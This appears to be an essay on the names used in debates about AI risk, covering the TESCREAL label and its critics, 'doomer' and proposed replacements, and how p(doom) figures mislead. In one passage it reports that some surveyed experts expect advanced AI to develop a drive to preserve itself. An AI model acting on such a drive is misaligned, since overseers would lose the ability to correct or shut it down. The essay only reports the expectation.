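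The same commenter then wrongly claimed that Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* has a whole chapter on improving human intelligence through selective breeding. Other readers looked it up. The chapter covers five possible routes to superintelligence, including biological enhancement, and gives selective breeding a single paragraph, mostly about why it would be slow and politically difficult. Bostrom was also discussing what might happen, not recommending it. The commenter admitted misremembering.

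Hughes and Sennesh's point about progressive wings has held up better. Another forum commenter cited the novels of Iain M. Banks, an avowed socialist, as an example. Their fictional society, the Culture, has routine genetic modification, benevolent AI rulers and no racial or gender hierarchy. In a later essay, Torres partly accommodates the objection by saying that the core of the bundle is a libertarian version of transhumanism, although the "T" in the acronym still stands for transhumanism as a whole.

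*Against TESCREALISM*, a blog post, objects to the form of the argument. It imagines an opponent of democracy who invents "Demotism", meaning any ideology based on rule by the people, uses the term to group democracy with fascism and communism, and concludes that democracy is dangerous. Anyone can discredit any view this way. The post also objects to judging views by their descent, since having a eugenicist for a great-great-grandfather doesn't make someone a eugenicist.

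The blogger's main example is Dave Troy's *Understanding TESCREAL*, an article on Silicon Valley's move to the right. Troy connected cosmism to Russian nationalism and suggested that the whole bundle was aligned with Vladimir Putin's agenda. The blogger replied that the only discussion of Putin on the Effective Altruism Forum was about how the invasion of Ukraine had raised the risk of the world ending. The label spread an accusation against one member of the group to all the others, as the Demotism example would lead us to expect.

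The objection is weaker against Gebru and Torres themselves, because their grouping isn't arbitrary. *Against TESCREALISM* traces effective altruism to MacAskill, Toby Ord and the philosopher Peter Singer, and says that none of them is a eugenicist. But Torres points out that Ord had written a defense of transhumanism with Bostrom and taken a post at Bostrom's institute before effective altruism existed. Torres also cites Singer's defense of infanticide for some disabled newborns. One forum commenter answered that Singer's argument concerns how much the child would enjoy life, not the gene pool. So the historical connections are real, but they don't show that donating for malaria nets is suspect.

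*Exploring the anti-TESCREAL ideology*, a forum post, traces the talk of secular apocalypse among critics of the bundle to theological disputes of the early and middle twentieth century. If a disreputable origin were enough to refute a position, that argument could be used against both sides.

Critics can keep the criticism without the guilt by association if they separate AI safety in general from particular versions of it. *Views on AI aren't binary* (2023) compares safety to justice, which nearly everyone values although they disagree about what it requires. On this view, the ideas Gebru and Torres criticize belong to one version of AI safety, and other people can build a better one. Some later work does not make this distinction. *Whose Safety?* (November 2026), a paper on anti-Blackness in AI, relies on Gebru and Torres for its account of the roots of the whole AI safety movement, which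 links even safety researchers with no interest in posthumans to those roots.

### Torres's defense and the replies

Torres's essay for skeptics opens with an imaginary Silicon Valley party. The guests, all modeled on real people, argue about whether AI should share human values, whether to delay building it, and whether biological humans should survive. But they all expect superintelligence to create a paradise among the stars. Torres says this worldview needs a name, and lists several that other writers have tried, including "The Mindset", the "Tech Right" and the "ideology of technological salvation".

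Torres prefers "TESCREAL" because it also records where the worldview came from. In the essay, Torres says the term answers two questions: which ideologies someone must mention to explain the race to superintelligence, and which ones hold that people should create posthumans. Torres gives four reasons why people in Silicon Valley dislike the term: they take it as abuse, associate it with two critics they consider "woke", wrongly think it implies that everyone in the bundle agrees, and find it absurd to group doomers with accelerationists.

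Torres concedes that calling "TESCREAL" a term of abuse "isn't entirely inaccurate", since they and Gebru introduced it for people they consider racist, sexist and dangerous. Torres finds it reasonable that people don't want the name, but says it still fits them. On LessWrong, where Torres also posted the essay, one reader replied that the same could be said of any slur, and that "not entirely inaccurate" was a grudging way to admit that the complaint was true. The reader also noted that the essay gives plenty of sources for its description of posthuman hopes but none for the accusations of racism. Torres had said the essay would not cover why the worldview is dangerous, and has given examples elsewhere, but the accusations in the essay still appear without evidence.

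Another reader suggested "posthumanists" instead. Some of the people it describes already accept the word, and a stranger can roughly guess its meaning, whereas nobody understands "TESCREAL" without an explanation. Torres thanked the reader and agreed that the acronym is strange, but objected that "posthumanism" has an unrelated meaning in the humanities, where others have called Torres a "critical posthumanist". A third participant proposed "technological posthumanism", to be shortened once the meaning was clear. That term would meet Torres's objection and name the belief Torres now treats as essential, but it would leave out the history of ideas.

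The sharpest factual dispute was over how many people in Silicon Valley are transhumanists. Torres wrote that nearly everyone there is. A LessWrong reader guessed 5 to 10% of adults there, and under 20% of employees at technology companies. Neither offered a survey, and they may have had different people in mind, since Torres's evidence comes mostly from founders and executives. Because Torres says that many transhumanists never use the word, a useful survey would have to ask whether people want to create a posthuman species, not whether they call themselves transhumanists.

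A few people have tried to reclaim the label. In 2023 Andreessen's Twitter profile described him as a "TESCREAList". He later removed the word, and Torres thinks this was probably because he realized it wasn't a compliment. A small group on Twitter combined the acronym with "LGBT" to call itself "LGBTESCREAL". One forum commenter wrote that the bundle was real and mostly good. The label is still pejorative, and it hasn't caught on the way "rationalist" did.

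### What people can check without the label

Readers can check most of the historical claims without the acronym, including when Huxley led the British Eugenics Society, who shared an office with Bostrom, and who funded DeepMind and Anthropic. They can also judge individual statements. Torres cites an email Bostrom sent to the Extropian mailing list asserting that Black people are less intelligent than white people, and says that Bostrom later apologized for a slur in it but not for the claim. Torres also quotes a paper in which Bostrom listed less intelligent people having more children as a possible threat to humanity's future. A forum commenter added that Bostrom hadn't considered that threat very important. These are serious matters, but the evidence is about Bostrom. The TESCREAL paper says such attitudes are widespread among AGI's builders, and showing that would require sampling many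 of them and comparing them with people in other fields.

Whether transhumanism is eugenics depends heavily on the definition of eugenics. Torres counts voluntary enhancement as "liberal eugenics", while many people associate the word with forced sterilization. One forum commenter suspected a gap between academic cultures, since mild versions of the idea are common in analytic philosophy but horrify scholars elsewhere in the humanities. The two sides could instead argue about whether parents should be allowed to select embryos for health or for intelligence, and whether governments should have any say in who has children.

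The paper's opening argument, that nobody can test AGI properly for safety, doesn't depend on eugenics, and many people in the bundle would accept it. Torres told Religion News Service that any attempt to realize the TESCREAL vision will end in human extinction. According to Brennan, Torres also supports a moratorium on AI research, perhaps a permanent one. By the usual definitions, that makes Torres both a doomer and a decel. Yudkowsky also wants an indefinite pause, and Brennan's question of how anyone would enforce one without the threat of military force applies to both.

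## Short names or full statements

People who reject the norm start from the practical problem that others need something to call a political movement. One critic on LessWrong pointed out that people would naturally talk about the doomers because they were spending tens of millions of dollars a year on a political program. The critic could call them "AI safety" people and be told that the term now meant a different group, or call them doomers and be told that this was rude. The critic chose the rude term over the inaccurate one, but promised to switch once the group agreed on a name for itself. The critic thought that finding a name was the group's job rather than its opponents'.

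The norm asks people to state claims and policies instead of using labels. That works well for answering one person, but less well for describing a coalition. Mowshowitz's *AI #156 Part 2* quotes the writer Jasmine Sun, who had heard in Washington that "MIRI-style doomers" were now regulars at some Republican Senate offices. No set of probabilities could have conveyed who was meeting senators. But "MIRI" identifies the people better than "doomers" does, and "people from MIRI and its allies" would have worked without the insult.

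### The names they gave up

*The Failed Strategy of Artificial Intelligence Doomers* (Landau-Taylor, 2025) describes why the group has no agreed name. Its members first called themselves AI safety advocates, until people with smaller worries, such as misinformation and biased algorithms, took up the term. They switched to "AI alignment", and the same thing happened. Yudkowsky then coined "AI notkilleveryoneism", hoping nobody else could take it over, but it never caught on within the group. Landau-Taylor says he regrets being rude and uses "AI Doomers" because he knows of no other clear, short name.

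At least one LessWrong reader disputed that the group had ever abandoned "AI safety", and many of its members still use the term. But it remains ambiguous. Torres (2026), in *AI Safety, Explained*, used it for the movement worried about extinction, and complained that the name sounds good because surely everyone wants AI to be safe. Two months later, in November 2026, Pinker promised in *Will We All Go Together When We Go?* (2026) to explain the difference between AI safety and AI doom, which treats the belief in doom as separate from AI safety.

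Using one name for a group also makes it easier to assign everyone in it the same strategy, as Landau-Taylor does in *The Failed Strategy of Artificial Intelligence Doomers*. He argues that the doomers want to slow AI down but can't explain why delay would lead to wiser decisions. When readers discussed the essay on LessWrong, some answered that they wanted the time for technical research on controlling AI, which builds up whether or not governments improve. Another reader said that most of the policy organizations mainly wanted more openness about AI development, more safety research and the groundwork for international agreements, rather than delay. Landau-Taylor could have used the word "doomer" and still avoided this mistake.

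### Headlines

Journalists have the most obvious need for a short word. Fortune (2025) opened an August article on Amodei and Jensen Huang, head of the chipmaker Nvidia, with "The doomers versus the optimists." After the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 with a warning about extinction, Lichtenberg (2026) could assume in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* that readers of a business magazine knew the term.

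Five days later, Euronews' *Doomers vs boosters* (2026) set Amodei against Huang again, although in January Amodei had told people to avoid "doomerism". The headline was hard to translate. The German, Spanish, Italian and Polish versions kept some form of "doomer", but the French version used "alarmistes". The Portuguese version used "céticos" (skeptics), although in English a skeptic about AI risk is someone who doubts the danger.

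Stewart told Shapira that he was "not a fan" of the word "doomer" but sympathized with journalists who need a short name for a group most readers have never heard of. He tries not to spread the word himself, and thinks fighting it is "kind of a hopeless battle". Shapira is more comfortable with it and uses it for his own side. Yet using one word for both MIRI's researchers and people who expect a biblical apocalypse makes it easier to discredit the researchers, which is what Shapira suspected Amodei of doing.

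The journalist Garrison Lovely found a reasonable compromise in a late-2025 article for *MIT Technology Review*, excerpted in Obsolete's *The Doomers Feel Undeterred*. Lovely opens with "It's a weird time to be an AI doomer", then immediately explains what these people believe and adds that many would rather call themselves advocates for AI safety. Lovely also includes their replies to critics. After OpenAI's GPT-5 disappointed many users in August 2025, David Sacks said that "the Doomer narratives were wrong", and a White House colleague said the idea that AGI was imminent had been wrong too. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, told Lovely that the case for worry "isn't about imminence". Readers who knew the group only by its label could not have known that Sacks's side was attacking a claim Russell didn't rely on.

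### Whether the labels match real groups

A short name is easier to defend if the people it covers think alike. In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) asked 111 AI experts, most of them academics, how far they agreed with nine statements about AI, and their answers formed two clusters. People who saw AI as a controllable tool tended to think that others overstate catastrophic risks, that future AIs will have no goals of their own, and that people can always switch them off. People who saw AI as an uncontrollable agent expected advanced systems to develop a drive to preserve themselves, and thought researchers should be concerned about catastrophe.

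The labels do correspond to something, but the groups overlap a great deal. About 77% of the experts agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, and 43% agreed that these risks are generally overstated. The two figures add up to 120%, so at least about a fifth must have agreed with both, and those people don't clearly belong to either side. Only 17% thought that safety work often slows important progress and wastes time, which is close to what e/acc accuses decels of doing.

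The links between beliefs could also be fairly loose. Field connected two beliefs if their correlation was at least 0.25, and at that minimum one answer accounts for only about 6% of the variation in the other. About one in ten of the people Field emailed replied. The sample was weakest for safety researchers, the group that matters most for the label "doomer". They made up 9% of the respondents, or ten people at most, and most of them came from the fellowship program that funded the survey.

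Field regretted that the online debate had become tribal, with people calling each other "doomer" and "accelerationist". Field named the clusters after beliefs instead. The name "AI as a controllable tool" is short enough to use repeatedly, and someone can give up that belief without leaving a group.

### What "doomer" means, and what might replace it

In arguments about AI, people use "doomer" for someone who thinks that extinction from AI is:

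- plausible enough to be worth some sacrifice to prevent, which includes many AI researchers and the laboratory heads who signed the 2023 statement;
- highly probable, but still worth trying to prevent, as Yudkowsky and others at MIRI believe;
- inevitable, so that there is no point in trying, which is a common meaning in arguments about climate change but a rare view among people worried about AI.

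Some people also use "doomer" for those who expect AI to put artists out of work, or even for those who think AI is doomed to stay weak. A good replacement would at least make clear that the person isn't a fatalist. Ideally, it would also distinguish someone who sees a 5% risk from someone who sees a 90% risk.

"AI pessimist" is short and polite, but it suits the person at 90% much better than the person at 5%, who probably expects things to go well and wants precautions anyway. The critic who had chosen to be rude thought the term wasn't terrible, but predicted that other groups would take it over as they had taken over "AI safety". "AI concerned" fits the person at 5% but badly understates Stewart's view, and it also covers parents who worry about chatbots and homework.

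Nevin Freeman looked for an alternative to "doomer" and settled on "AI prepper". The word "prepper" suggests someone who expects a disaster and plans to survive it, for example by stocking a bunker. Most doomers want to prevent the disaster, and few think a bunker would help.

Yudkowsky's "notkilleveryoneism" describes its supporters' position best. It names the outcome they want to prevent, it excludes fatalists, and a person can hold it whether they put the risk at 5% or 95%. But the word is awkward to say or print, and it implies that everyone outside the group doesn't mind killing everyone. An opponent who thinks the danger is imaginary could fairly object to that.

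Rob Bensinger, who works at MIRI, proposed "AGI risk fractionalists" for people with a p(doom) under 2%, "AGI-wary" for those at about 2 to 20%, "AGI-alarmed" for 20 to 80% and "AGI-grim" for anything higher. He suggested separate terms, such as "AGI eventualists", for views on whether and when to build AGI. This is the only proposal here that separates the forecast from the policy, which "doomer" combines. But readers would need a glossary, and Stewart's range of 60 to 90% would span both "AGI-alarmed" and "AGI-grim".

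### Optimists and pessimists

Writers who want a neutral pair of names often choose "optimist" and "pessimist", but these also mislead. Yglesias (2024), in *What the AI debate is really about*, argues that few people raising safety concerns say humanity is doomed. He points out that an unregulated electricity market would cause terrible pollution, but nobody calls supporters of utility regulation "electricity doomers". He also thinks that most supposed optimists aren't especially optimistic about AI. In his view, they doubt that superintelligence is coming and see AI as one more technology in Silicon Valley's hype cycle.

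Yglesias returned to the subject in February 2026 with Slow Boring's *A.I. progress is giving me writer's block*. He wrote that many people are hopeful about AI's results because they expect little of its abilities. Mowshowitz used this point to defend calling such people "pessimistic". He thought they resisted the word because they wanted the good associations of "optimist".

The economist DeLong (2026), for example, predicts in *Reacting to Matt Yglesias's Confession* that AI will be immensely valuable as a way to search and recombine what people already know, but denies that it will ever outthink or dominate us. Calling him an optimist or a pessimist would hide half of his view, because he is hopeful about the results and doubtful about the technology's power.

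Field's survey gives this pattern some support. On a scale from 1 to 5, safety researchers averaged 3.57 when asked whether existing methods could produce AGI, while people working in industry averaged 2.29. The difference is in the direction Yglesias would expect, but the survey included very few safety researchers.

"Optimist" can also describe someone who is optimistic about politics and thinks countries can agree on a treaty to prevent superintelligence, or someone who expects AI to replace humanity and looks forward to it. "AI risk skeptic", which Field uses, is much clearer because it specifies which claim the person doubts.

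### The search for an opposite of "doomer"

In early June 2023, Yudkowsky asked for a name for people who thought nothing could go wrong with AI, one about as short as "doomer" and no less polite. He thought "AI lemmings" was ruder, "AI utopians" was inaccurate and a word based on "Pollyanna" was too long. Mowshowitz's best idea was "Faithers", which Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook and the main funder of Open Philanthropy, had also suggested. Readers offered "Vroomers", "Sunnysiders" and "Mary Sues", after the implausibly perfect heroines of amateur fiction. The economist Tyler Cowen's "Doers" was probably the kindest.

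One reader proposed "deniers", as in climate change. Another objected that climate scientists have an enormous body of measurements, while the evidence on AI risk might amount to a hundred data points. The second reader also objected to "Faithers" because, like "deniers", it implied that an open question was settled.

Bensinger replied to Yudkowsky by describing three positions among the unworried. Some people think AGI will be business as usual, meaning it won't be very powerful, won't improve very fast and will be easy enough to regulate. Others think any sufficiently intelligent system will be kind, or that if it kills everyone, that will be for the best. Bensinger called the third position "blind empiricism". Its supporters think real scientists don't speculate about future dangers, and people should build the technology and respond to problems once they happen.

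"Faithers" breaks the norm because it is a name used by outsiders and accuses people of believing something without evidence. Yudkowsky's condition about politeness doesn't make it acceptable. Shapira describes him as hating "doomer" and finding it insulting, so a word with exactly the same level of respect would be insulting too. Mowshowitz complained six months later that e/acc's names made conversation impossible, so he may have changed his mind by then.

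Bensinger came much closer to the norm, because each of his positions is a claim that someone can argue with. Evidence about AI's capabilities could persuade someone who expects business as usual, but not someone who expects a superintelligence to be kind. His word "blind" is insulting, though, and he admitted that the people he meant wouldn't describe themselves so bluntly. "Wait for direct evidence" would have described the same position in words they might accept.

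### Stewart's position in full

Instead of the four words "Stewart is a doomer", someone following the norm could write, "Stewart thinks there is a 60 to 90% chance that superintelligent AI kills everyone, puts the chance of disaster above 90% if someone builds it with current methods, and hopes that nobody will."

Readers of the longer sentence learn what the label left out, which is how likely Stewart thinks the disaster is, what it depends on, and that he thinks people can still avoid it. Anyone who took "doomer" in its fatalist sense would have assumed he thought the disaster was unavoidable. Readers can also disagree with a specific claim, such as his figure for current methods.

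But the sentence is 33 words long, so an article that introduced ten people this way would use over 300 words on the introductions alone. The reporter would also have to ask each person for their figures and check that they were still current, and many politicians and executives would refuse to give any. A reporter could instead write, in 14 words, "Stewart thinks superintelligence would probably kill everyone and wants people not to build it." This version omits the condition about current methods but keeps the forecast and the policy.

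Within about a minute, Stewart gave Shapira three different answers, any of which a journalist could accurately report as his p(doom). When Shapira first asked for it, Stewart wanted to know which question he was answering, then gave the two figures above. He said he offered a range to show that he wasn't measuring anything. Shapira then pressed him for one number, defining doom as the future of the universe holding less value, in a couple of decades, than its past, and Stewart said 75%.

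The word "doom" causes some of this trouble. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) notes that it generally covers human extinction, permanent disempowerment or the collapse of civilization, and that there is no standard method for estimating its probability. Two people can agree on every detail of the future and still give different figures, because one may count survival without power as doom and the other may not.

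A single figure also combines two separate estimates. If the only danger comes from superintelligence, then:

p(doom) = (chance that someone builds it) × (chance of doom if they do)

Suppose one person sees a 10% chance that anyone builds it and a 90% chance of doom if they do, while another sees a 90% chance that someone builds it and a 10% chance of doom if they do. Both have a p(doom) of 9%, but the first thinks building it would be close to suicide and the second thinks it would probably be fine. Stewart's overall figure of 75% and conditional figure of at least 90% would imply at most an 83% chance that someone builds it with current methods, which leaves about one chance in six for the outcome he hopes for. This calculation is rough because he gave the two figures under different definitions of doom.

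People often leave out the time frame as well. After Coxon resigned, Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment research at Anthropic, put the odds of human extinction within the next decade at over 10%. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) compared this with Geoffrey Hinton's estimate of a 10 to 20% chance that AI causes extinction, but gave no time frame for Hinton's figure. If Hinton means any time in the future, Hubinger is more worried than he is, even though their numbers look similar.

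On the Effective Altruism Forum, one writer argued that people worried about AI should stop using "p(doom)", partly because giving a high figure had become a way to show membership of the group. A commenter added that the term makes the risk sound fixed, when it depends on what people do about it. Rob Miles, who makes videos about AI safety, reportedly defended the term, saying that people would otherwise argue over whether doom will happen, yes or no, and that arguing over a range is an improvement. He has a point if the people arguing mean the same event and the same deadline.
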